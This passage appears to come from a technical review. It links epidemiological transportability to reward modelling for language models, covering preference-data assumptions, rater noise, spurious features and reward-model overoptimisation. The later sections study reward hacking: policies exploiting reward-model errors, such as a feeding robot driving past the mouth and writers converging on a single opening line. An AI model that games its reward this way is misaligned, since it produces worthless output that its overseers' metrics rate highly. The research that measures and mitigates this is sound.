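The trial gives no reason to prefer any of these predictions. At most one can be right, so saying "the effect is the same" means assuming it is the same on a particular scale.

Some evidence suggests that a treatment's effect varies less between groups of patients when it is measured as a ratio of risks rather than a difference. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, cite data on blood-pressure drugs that reduced the five-year risk of stroke by 40% both for people with a 1.5% risk and for people with a 20% risk. The reduction was 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second. Jonathan Deeks found in 2002, across several hundred meta-analyses, that relative measures usually varied less between trials than differences did. Charles Poole and colleagues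 later objected that the usual tests detect variation in differences more easily, which weakens this evidence. A constant difference can also be impossible, since a reduction of 5 points from a baseline risk of 3% would leave a risk of −2%.

Colnet and colleagues argue that the risk difference is generally easier to carry over to other patients than the risk ratio. Suppose people with traits $X$ have an average outcome of $b(X)$ without treatment and $b(X)+m(X)$ with it. The risk difference in a population is the average of $m(X)$, so researchers need to adjust only for traits that affect $m$. The population's risk ratio also depends on $b$, because people with a high baseline risk count for more in it. This is a good argument when $m$ depends on few traits. For yes-or-no outcomes, $m$ often depends on everything that affects $b$, since a drug can't prevent more heart attacks than would have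 happened without it. Colnet and colleagues acknowledge that $m$ can then be separated from $b$ only for some baseline risks.

Knowing how a treatment works can help in choosing a scale. Colnet and colleagues use Russian roulette as an example of a harmful treatment. One round kills a sixth of the people who would otherwise have survived. It raises a 10% risk of death to 25%, and a 40% risk to 50%. The risk difference and the risk ratio both change, but the survival ratio is 5/6 in each case. If the heart drug prevents half the attacks that would otherwise happen, the risk ratio is constant and the 20% prediction is right. If it removes a separate cause that strikes everyone with the same probability, the survival ratio is constant and the correct prediction is 37%.

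A further drawback of the odds ratio is that its overall value can change with the mix of people, even when it is constant in every subgroup. In another of Colnet and colleagues' examples, it is about 0.17 among women and 0.17 among men, but 0.26 for everyone together.

Mollan (2021) shows how much the scale can affect a reported result. When researchers transported trial results on the HIV drug efavirenz to a cohort of patients, the hazard ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour fell from 2.3 to 1.8. The difference in rates hardly changed, from 5.1 to 5.4 extra cases per 1,000 person-years. A reader of the ratio would conclude that the drug was less harmful in the target, while a reader of the difference would see about the same harm. (Both transported estimates were imprecise enough to include no effect.)

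In the preterm-birth trials, neither the risk ratio nor the risk difference from Meis carried over to PROLONG. The risk with the injection in PROLONG was 23%, whereas the Meis risk ratio predicts about 14% and the Meis risk difference predicts 3%.

Researchers can avoid choosing a scale by predicting outcomes with and without treatment separately, but they then need to measure every trait that affects the outcome and differs between the populations.

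### Should study samples be representative?

In 2013 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman and colleagues argued that researchers should avoid recruiting a representative sample of the people their results are for. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* explains that they thought it often more fruitful to study several unrepresentative groups, because combining groups can hide an effect. If a drug helps the young and harms the old by the same amount, a sample with equal numbers of each shows an average effect of zero. If only 5% of patients are old, a representative trial of 1,000 people includes just 50 who can provide evidence of the harm.

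Unrepresentative samples are easiest to justify when researchers want to understand a mechanism. Biologists choose similar mice rather than representative ones so that fewer differences between the animals obscure the result. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's study of British doctors, which began in 1951, helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer, even though the doctors were not typical of the population.

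Describing a population is a different task. *The ECOUTER methodology for stakeholder engagement in translational research* gives the example of estimating how many people have type 2 diabetes in order to plan a service, for which a representative sample is crucial. An average treatment effect also describes a population, because it depends on the mix of people. With a random sample from the target population, researchers don't need to know which traits change the effect. With an unrepresentative sample, they have to identify those traits, measure them and cover their full range. This can be hard, as in the electricity reports in the previous section, where adjusting for household data did not remove the bias from the choice of early sites.

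The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. Oversampling old patients is a good way to learn how age changes an effect, as long as researchers reweight before reporting an average. Recruiting whoever volunteers doesn't have this advantage. For a learned reward, Rothman's argument applies well to the items that people judge. A planner needs an accurate penalty for blocking a pedestrian crossing, even if that rarely happens on the track, so engineers should deliberately collect ratings of rare and dangerous scenes. The argument applies less well to the judges if the model averages their tastes and records nothing about them.

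### Counterparts for a learned reward

Exchangeability corresponds to the earlier assumption that the setting doesn't change how a given kind of judge rates a given item. Positivity also applies, but it must cover both the kinds of judge and the kinds of item. The treatment-version condition here requires the same label to describe the same experience. This can fail, since passengers who know that a safety engineer can take over may rate a fast bend more highly than passengers riding alone. The assumption about vaccines has a counterpart too, because residents may not mind one car taking a shortcut down their street but object to a thousand.

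The scale used to measure an effect also matters. A difference between two Bradley-Terry scores is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one response to the other. Suppose adding a source to a response multiplies those odds by 4 for every judge. Without the source, half the judges would prefer the response 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. With the source, these figures rise to 97% and 31%, so the overall rate goes from 50% to 64%. A model that ignores who is judging would estimate a factor of only 1.8. If all the judges had started at 50%, it would have correctly estimated 4. The learned score for adding a source can therefore change with the mix of judges, even though the source multiplies every judge's odds by the same factor.

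Engineers can use something like a trial's randomisation when they collect ratings, but not when they collect demonstrations, because demonstrators such as expert drivers choose their own actions. Trials also record the outcome of interest, such as a stroke, while engineers have to infer a reward from choices or ratings.

Epidemiologists can compare trial participants with target patients before treating anyone, because giving a drug doesn't change who the patients are or how old they were at the start. But a planner's actions help determine which situations arise, so an engineer who checks positivity against the city's current traffic may miss situations that arise once the planner is in use.

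## What preference data must contain for a language model's reward model to generalise

A language model's reward model has to score responses that nobody has rated, often for people who have rated nothing. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) examine when this can work, with a framework that epidemiologists use to analyse trials.

### Comparisons as treatments

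In this account, each comparison is a treatment. A person sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and the outcome is a label for the response they prefer. People would have a preference about any comparison, but the data contain only their preferences about the ones they saw, just as a clinical trial shows how each patient fared only under the treatment they received.

Three assumptions make up for the missing preferences. Consistency means that the recorded label is the preference the person would have whenever they faced that comparison. No unobserved confounding means that the people who judged a comparison have, on average, the same preferences about it as everybody else. Positivity, which trials also need, means that every prompt and pair of responses had some chance of appearing. If all three hold, and a share $p$ of the people who judged a comparison preferred $y$, the Bradley-Terry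 model gives

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Unlimited preference data would identify the difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt, but not the overall level of the scores.

Positivity is not achievable in practice for texts. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{47}$ ten-word responses, and although most are gibberish, the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the responses in any data set. Usually only one person judges each comparison, so the data don't give a reliable estimate of $p$ even for the texts that do appear.

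### Features in place of texts

People judge texts by properties that recur from one text to another, such as accuracy, politeness and length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore work with latent features, which are unrecorded properties of the texts that affect the reward. Some are properties of the prompt, such as its topic or the kind of task. Others are properties of the response, such as its length, or of the prompt and response together, such as whether the response follows the instructions.

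Two further assumptions replace positivity over texts. Latent sufficiency means the features capture everything about the texts that affects the reward. Latent positivity means every combination of features, for the prompt and both responses, had some chance of appearing. If both hold, judgements of old responses apply to new ones with the same features.

A developer has to consider the prompt's features even though both responses answer the same prompt. A good summary is more concise than a good short story, so the effect of conciseness on preference depends on the task. If all the concise responses in the data are summaries, the data don't show how concise people want a story to be.

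The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. A longer list of features is more likely to be sufficient, but 20 yes-or-no features already allow about a million combinations, and some are rare. Complete answers, for example, are seldom brief. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. If the effects of the features simply add up, a model can learn each one without seeing every combination, but the features still have to vary separately.

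Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how well reward models generalise when two features are correlated in the training data. They used UltraFeedback, a public data set that scores responses for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to label pairs of responses. They then built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, which differed in how strongly the two features were correlated, and trained reward models on only the texts and labels. The table shows how often the models picked the better response in new pairs.

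| Correlation in training | Accuracy on pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on pairs where the features conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

If one response is both more truthful and more obedient than the other, it is preferred whatever weights the two features have. Only pairs in which the features conflict show how much each one matters. If the score differences follow a bell curve, such pairs make up half the data when the correlation between the features is 0, but only 14% when it is 0.9. A test on data from the same source would hardly reveal the problem, because accuracy there falls by only 1.7 points. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third row is closest to what a developer would ordinarily get.

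### When users write the prompts they judge

Companies often collect preferences from chatbot users, who each write a prompt and then choose between two answers to it. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Expertise is then a confounder, because it affects both which comparisons appear in the data and how they are labelled.

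Suppose experts prefer a technical answer to a specialised question 90% of the time, and other users only 20% of the time. If experts write 80% of the specialised questions, technical answers win $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 76\%$ of the comparisons. The reward model therefore scores them 1.15 points higher, which is right for this mix of users. Then a hospital offers the chatbot to patients, who ask equally specialised questions about their own diagnoses, and experts now write only 10% of such questions. Technical answers would win just 27% of comparisons, but the reward model still scores them higher. Its scores reflect the original mix of users, and collecting more data in the same way would not correct them.

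If the developer had recorded who was an expert, the model could have learned a separate preference for each group, but only if some non-experts had judged specialised questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this requirement overlap, which is positivity within each group of users. Showing prompts to randomly chosen people would provide overlap and remove the confounding.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with HH-RLHF, a data set from Anthropic. One part contains ordinary requests judged for helpfulness, and the other contains provocative prompts judged for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added artificial labels showing how someone with the opposite aim would judge each pair of responses, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the judge's aim matched the type of prompt. They trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 comparisons and gave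 each model the judge's aim as an input.

The plain model takes the aim as one more input. The two-headed model first summarises the text without using the aim, then scores the summary separately for each aim. The adversarial model adds a network that learns to predict the aim from the summary, while the rest of the model learns to make that prediction impossible. This discourages the model from retaining the type of prompt in the summary. The table gives accuracy on new comparisons in which the aim and the prompt did not match.

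| Matching comparisons in training | Plain | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (aim unrelated to prompt) | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When every training comparison matched, all three models did only slightly better than guessing on comparisons that did not match, and the more elaborate models did worst. They scored 64% to 68% on new comparisons that did match, so a test on familiar data would again not have revealed the problem.

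The models were given each judge's aim, which makes the experiment easier in one respect than real life, where a company rarely knows why a user preferred an answer.

### Noisier raters

Preferences can stay the same while the people expressing them become less consistent, for example because they are in a hurry. If $s$ measures the noise, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r(x,y')}{s}\right)$$

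With $s=1$, a reward gap of 1 means that raters choose the better response 73% of the time. If the noise doubles, they choose it 62% of the time. A model still fitted with $s=1$ then learns a gap of 0.5. The ranking is unchanged, so a system that picks the highest-scoring response behaves as before.

A change in the learned reward gap between two responses matters when something else is measured on the same scale. Suppose the better response requires a paid search, and the developer subtracts 0.7 points for its cost. The search is worthwhile if the learned gap is 1 but not if it is 0.5, even though people's preferences are the same in both cases.

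The usual penalty in RLHF for straying from the original language model has the same problem. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. Suppose the original model gives two responses equal probability and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A learned reward gap of 1 raises the better response's probability to 88%, but a gap of 0.5 raises it to only 73%. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that the penalty and the noise appear in this method only as the ratio $\lambda/s$. If the noise doubles and the developer leaves the setting for this ratio unchanged, the language model stays closer to the original, just as if the penalty weight had doubled.

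Choices alone can't separate the size of the rewards from the amount of noise. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) separates them by treating the reward as a weighted sum of known features and requiring the weights to add up to 1. This normalisation doesn't show how many points to deduct for a paid search. A developer could find out by including the search's cost in the comparisons, since noise would then shrink the estimated value of the better answer and the estimated penalty for the search by the same factor.

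Uneven noise is harder to correct. If raters are less consistent about medical answers than about jokes, the reward model will learn too small a gap between good and bad medical answers, and training will improve the jokes more. Numerical ratings have a related problem. *PEBS* (2026) observes that some raters use only part of a 0–100 scale while others use all of it, so pooling their scores models an average rater who matches no actual rater. It corrects for this by estimating how each rater uses the scale.

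### Separating causes from correlates

Longer responses are often better, which makes it hard to tell whether raters like length itself. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates preferences that depend only on content, but content and length share a hidden cause, and the reward model has only a noisy measure of content. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, though its true effect is zero. This weight improves prediction because length carries information about content that the noisy measure misses, but it makes the reward model overrate responses that a language model has padded without improving. The paper's correction brings the weight to about zero, but it requires knowing in advance that length is the problem. Where raters do want more detail, the correction could remove part of what they want.

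Other methods get this knowledge from elsewhere. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes that the true reward depends only on attributes such as factuality and relevance. It adds artificial training examples to make the model respond to those attributes and ignore others, such as formatting. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses the reasons people give for their choices. In its experiments with simulated robots, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicted only 54% of preferences correctly in unfamiliar versions of a picking task.

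*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which needs neither a list of attributes nor reasons. CausalRM splits the language model's internal summary of a prompt and response into two parts and calculates the reward from the first part only. A penalty limits how much information the first part can hold. Another network learns to predict preferences from the second part, while the encoder that makes the split learns to prevent this. A decoder has to reconstruct the original summary from both parts, so the model can't discard what it doesn't use.

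Yang and colleagues trained the model on mathematical solutions and on HH-RLHF dialogues, then tested it on other data sets. It chose the better response 85.6% of the time on unseen mathematics, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. On unseen dialogue it scored 62.3%, against 59.7% for the standard model and 60.7% for the best alternative. The standard model was slightly better on two of the nine unseen data sets.

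CausalRM's advantage was larger when a phrase was deliberately correlated with preference in the training data. Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred training responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was unrelated to quality. Compared with training on unaltered data, scores on unseen dialogue fell by 5.8 points for the standard model, 2.5 for InfoRM and 1.1 for CausalRM. InfoRM also limits the information in the summary but does not split it, so much of CausalRM's protection may come from limiting the information.

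These gains are useful, but "causal" overstates what the method learns. Its training objective depends only on the texts and labels. If raters in one population like length, and raters in another like something that always accompanies length, the two populations can produce identical data, and CausalRM would learn the same reward from both. The adversarial step doesn't help, because it pushes information that predicts preferences out of the second part whether or not that information reflects a cause.

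### Tests across domains, languages and groups

High scores on standard benchmarks are weak evidence that a reward model generalises. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses unseen prompts and lists only one earlier benchmark that does the same, the human-preference part of PPE. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) cites research questioning whether accuracy on fixed benchmarks predicts how well a reward model works in training.

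*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to what a user asks for. Each item has four responses in different styles and four prompts, each of which makes a different response the best one. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for precise legal wording, while a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly between two responses 70% of the time. No model picked the best of four responses more than 49% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

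Accuracy varied by domain. The model with the highest pairwise score, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, got 73% on chat and safety, 68% on writing and 66% on reasoning. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning often changed the ranking of the responses. The Skywork model ranked the responses in the same order for all three wordings in 58% of cases. A prompted language model about thirty times larger was just as accurate, but did so in only 16% of cases. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, all in English, so real requests may be easier or harder.

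Matching a reward model to individual users' preferences is also difficult. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model scored below 76% in every domain, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

Translation alone seems to barely lower the accuracy of a reward model trained on several languages. *mR3* (2025) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron-Multilingual-49B scored 89.6% on the original RewardBench and 89.0% on a translated version, but only 68.4% on IndoPref, a separate Indonesian benchmark. IndoPref's items may simply be harder, but the comparison suggests that translating familiar questions is a lenient test of how a model will do in another country. *mR3*'s own model has 14 billion parameters to Nemotron's 49 billion but a higher average accuracy, which the paper attributes to multilingual training data.

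A reward model can also raise or lower its scores for all responses in one language by the same amount. This doesn't change how those responses rank against each other, so accuracy within the language is unaffected. It would matter if a developer used one minimum score for every language, or if the language model could choose which language to answer in. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) looks for this kind of bias by giving reward models and AI judges the same professionally translated material in 22 languages.

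A similar distinction applies to bias between users. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested the same Skywork model by changing only the user's race or gender in the prompt. The model gave identical responses higher scores when the user was white or male. Every response to a prompt receives this bonus, so it doesn't train a language model to answer differently. But the paper also found that the reward model gives higher scores to responses tailored to the version of the prompt it is scoring, which encourages the language model to treat the groups differently.

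*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with American opinion surveys. Elle used each model to score every possible answer to each question, turned the scores into percentages and measured how closely they matched each group's answers. The models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, and prompting them to reflect a particular group was not enough to overcome the bias. How well a model matched the public overall depended mostly on which model it was. Some of that variation may be unrelated to opinions, because doubling a model's scores makes its percentages more extreme without changing its ranking of the answers.

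### Better data or better models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changes in architecture have inherent limits and recommend targeted data collection instead. Developers could show raters pairs that differ in only one feature, ask for their reasons, and choose the comparisons the model is least certain about.

The HH-RLHF experiment supports this for data with no overlap, where no architecture helped. Architecture made a large difference once there was a little overlap. The adversarial model scored 58.9% when trained with 10% mismatched comparisons, slightly more than the plain model scored with 30%. With 20%, it did better than the plain model did when aims and prompts were unrelated. A better model can therefore learn from far fewer mismatched comparisons, but it still needs some.

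Training for the worst case doesn't remove the need for preference data that adequately cover the features that determine reward. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, train a language model to do well under any distribution of preferences within a set distance of the training data. Their method outperformed earlier ones on mixtures of preferences it was not trained on. But its guarantees assume that rewards are linear in known features and that the training data cover those features adequately.

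The best evidence that data matters comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). In one of its examples, a user is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others would want a secular one, but raters can't express a preference for the religious reply if the language model never generates it. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, preferences varied widely between traditional and secular values. Yet when language models generated four responses in the ordinary way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model for four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

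Zhang and colleagues then tried to train language models towards particular values, using three fine-tuning methods. Models trained on ordinary responses beat the originals little more often than chance, even when the responses came from 21 different models, whereas those trained on deliberately varied responses from a single model beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. The choice of responses mattered far more than the choice of training method. The experiment is somewhat artificial, because an AI judge both labelled the training data and graded the results, and because the researchers trained language models directly instead of fitting separate reward models.

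Zhang and colleagues used the same approach to collect over 233,000 comparisons from people in five countries. Some prompts came from the raters and others were set in advance. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which helps separate differences in what people want from differences in what they ask about. Raters also explained 44% of their choices.

Whoever collects preference data has to know which qualities to vary between responses. A request for diverse values produces religious and secular replies to a grieving user, but it is unlikely to produce a pair in which one response is truthful but ignores an instruction and the other is false but follows it. Without such pairs, a reward model can't learn how to weigh truthfulness against following instructions.

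## When optimising the learned reward changes the inputs it has to judge

Training a language model against a reward model puts the reward model in a new environment, even if the users, prompts and raters stay the same. The language model produces more high-scoring responses, some of which score well because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them. Both kinds may have been rare in the raters' comparisons, in which case the comparisons contain little that could correct the reward model's mistakes.

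Even harmless-looking errors can make a selected response worse than its score suggests. Suppose the quality of a language model's responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score adds an independent error with the same spread. If the developer generates 1,000 responses and picks the one with the highest score, that score will be about 4.6 points above average, but on average half of the lead will come from error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that under these assumptions stricter selection still improves quality, but by less than the scores suggest. In their experiments, quality eventually fell while the scores kept rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. The real errors must therefore be more harmful than the independent errors assumed here.

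### How far a small error can grow

Let $p(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ in the reward model's training data, $q(y)$ its probability under the new policy, and $e(y)$ the error in its score. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q|e| = \sum_y p(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,|e(y)| \;\le\; \max_y \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \times \mathbb{E}_p|e|$$

The average error under the new policy is at most the training error times the largest density ratio, which is the greatest factor by which the new policy makes any response more common. Positivity only requires this ratio to be finite, but the bound loosens as the ratio grows.

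Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average training error is 0.01. If the new policy makes some responses a hundred times as common, the bound allows an average error of 1, the largest possible. This can happen if 99% of the original responses are worth 0.9 and scored correctly, while the other 1% are worth 0 but score 1. The average error on the original responses is then 0.01. A policy that maximises the score writes only the worthless responses, so the average error on its responses is 1 and its regret is 0.9.

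For low regret, the training data must cover the best policy as well as the learned one. The learned policy scores at least as high as the best policy on the learned reward, so it can be worse on the true reward only if the reward model overrates it or underrates the best policy. If neither policy makes any response more than $C$ times as common as it is in the training data, regret is at most $2C$ times the average training error. With $C = 100$, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 requires an average training error of at most 0.0005.

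In 2024, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues named the gap between low error and low regret the error-regret mismatch. They proved that a small enough error guarantees low regret if the data distribution covers every case. But for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions still allow high regret. In the example, a developer who demanded an average error of 0.0001 would be no safer if one in 10,000 responses were overrated.

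The same thing happens when a developer doesn't change the language model but picks the highest-scoring of $N$ responses. A response that the model writes with probability $3/N$ will appear at least once among $N$ samples more than 95% of the time, and it will then be picked if the reward model overrates it enough. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses this to construct cases in which regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt N$ times the reward model's error, so taking a hundred times as many samples can multiply the regret by ten.

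For long texts, the largest ratio is usually too big for the bound to be useful. If a new policy doubles the probability of each word in a hundred-word response, the whole response becomes about $10^{30}$ times as likely. The bound is more informative if the true reward and the learned one both depend on only a few features, because then only the ratios for combinations of those features matter. The condition on the learned reward matters because a reward model that also responds to an irrelevant phrase can go wrong when the phrase becomes common, even if the data cover the features people care about well.

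### Separating three sources of error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use a less demanding measure of coverage, the root mean square of the density ratio over the training data:

$$C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p\big[(q/p)^2\big]}$$

The error in the policy's average reward is then at most $C$ times the root-mean-square training error. In the example, $C$ is 10 and this training error is 0.1, so the bound is again 1.

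Developers also estimate a policy's performance from a limited number of responses, and subtract the usual penalty for diverging from the original model. They calculate this penalty from $\ell = \log(q/p)$ for each response, where $p$ is the original model's probability, and often clip extreme values to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ to keep training stable. Tang and colleagues bound the gap between this estimate and the policy's true performance by the sum of three terms. The last column gives their values for the example, with 10,000 prompts, one response to each, 95% confidence, a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.1 and clipping at $\tau = 2$.

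| Source of error | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | $(1+2\lambda\tau)\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}$ | 0.04 |
| Reward shift | $C$ × root-mean-square training error | 1 |
| Clipping | $\lambda$ × average amount cut off $\lvert\ell\rvert$ | 0.26 |

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $K$ the number of responses to each, and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. Testing on more prompts reduces only the sampling error. A higher clipping threshold reduces the clipping error but makes the sampling term larger, so Tang and colleagues recommend raising the threshold as the sample grows.

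They also show that $C$ is at most the product of one factor for new prompts and another for the new policy. If each is 3, reward-model errors can grow ninefold. This matters for a company that launches a newly trained model in a new market, because the prompts and the policy change at once. The reward-shift term is hard to measure, though, because calculating the training error requires the true reward.

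### What a KL penalty secures

The usual penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(q/p)$ under the new policy. It limits how common a rare kind of response can become. If the reward model overrates 1% of the original policy's responses, a divergence of 0.1 allows their share to rise to about 8%, a divergence of 1 allows about 36%, and a divergence of about 4.6 allows 100%.

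The KL penalty rises only with the logarithm of the density ratio, while the error can rise with the ratio itself. A model that now writes only responses it used to write one time in a million gets a penalty of 13.8, just three times the penalty for responses it used to write one time in a hundred. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that KL is therefore too weak, and adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. This penalty would be 99 for the one-in-a-hundred responses and 999,999 for the one-in-a-million ones.

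Huang and colleagues make a small change to direct preference optimisation. Their guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy the developer hopes to match, which is an improvement on having to cover every policy that training might produce. The trained model should never be much worse than the original. However, the guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer the same guarantee for preferences in general.

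If scores have no upper limit, a KL penalty can fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size increases. Suppose an error of at least $t$ occurs with probability $1/t^2$. A policy can write responses with an error of 1,000 or more 1% of the time, which adds at least 10 points to its average score for a divergence of about 0.08. If it instead writes responses with an error of a million or more once in 100,000 times, it also gains at least 10 points, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. Quality doesn't have to improve in either case.

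Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Their tests on two open reward models suggested light tails, but they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 rules out the heavy-tailed case, but the earlier example shows that a policy can still end up producing only worthless responses.

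### Accurate rewards and failed robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed early on that a learned reward's accuracy on familiar data can be a poor guide to its reliability elsewhere. They generated preferences from a known true reward in three simulated robot tasks, fitted rewards to more than 52,000 comparisons, and then trained robots on the learned rewards.

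| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the person's face, so the learned reward favoured moving further in that direction rather than getting closer to the mouth. Moving in that direction brings the spoon closer only until it reaches the mouth, and the trained robot carried on past that point towards the back of the head. The failed policies scored higher on the learned reward than the successful ones, so the training algorithm had worked as intended.

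Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the reward relies on something that merely accompanies success. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching robot, and causal reward models such as Yang and colleagues' are built for the same purpose in language. Removing inputs would not have fixed the feeding robot, though, because the spoon's position is relevant and the learned reward used it wrongly.

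### Overoptimisation in language models

To measure overoptimisation without paying for millions of human judgements, Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised against those, and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

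$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d) \;\text{ for best-of-}N, \qquad R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) \;\text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ the damage from overoptimisation. For best-of-$N$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, so it had about the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods.

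Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 family. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-$N$ measurements with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and newer reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how the best achievable gain depends on the number $M$ of comparisons, and found that it grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

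where $K$ is now the allowed KL divergence. The theory behind the formula treats responses as independent draws from a bell curve. Comparisons can identify a good response only among those that raters have seen, and the best of many draws improves very slowly as their number grows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the experiment, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

The practical advice is to let the allowed divergence grow with $\log M$. A smaller allowance wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The law fits closely, though a plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest reward model. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model, and have not yet tested the law on models they trained.

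Better accuracy doesn't always make a reward model safer to optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), language models of up to 14 billion parameters judged pairs of stories, and a writer model learned from their judgements of its own stories. A larger judge, treated as the gold standard, rated the results. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on human-written stories at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with a judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating.

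Within the training of a single reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. Writers trained by reasoning judges lost more after their peak, an average of 130 rating points compared with 60 for other writers. One rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a writer whose judge had no special training.

These results depend heavily on the gold judge, which answered without reasoning and came from the same family of models. When a different judge compared pairs of stories, it chose the one by the writer trained with an immediate-answer judge only 42 times out of 80. In one setting, 94% of the stories by such a writer at its peak began with the same line, which few human readers would like. Raychev and colleagues therefore give good evidence that optimisation can change the ranking of judges, but weak evidence about which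 kind of judge leads to better stories.

### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

The obvious remedy is to collect new judgements of the optimised model's outputs and retrain the reward model on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this with small language models, with a larger gold model providing the judgements. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero at high divergence. In later rounds it stayed positive, and the gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed.

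Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The best results came from training the reward model on the data from all rounds and restarting the language model from its original version each time. When training continued from the previous round's language model, a better reward model often failed to correct the overoptimised behaviour that the language model had already learned. Wolf and colleagues used models with well under a billion parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger ones.

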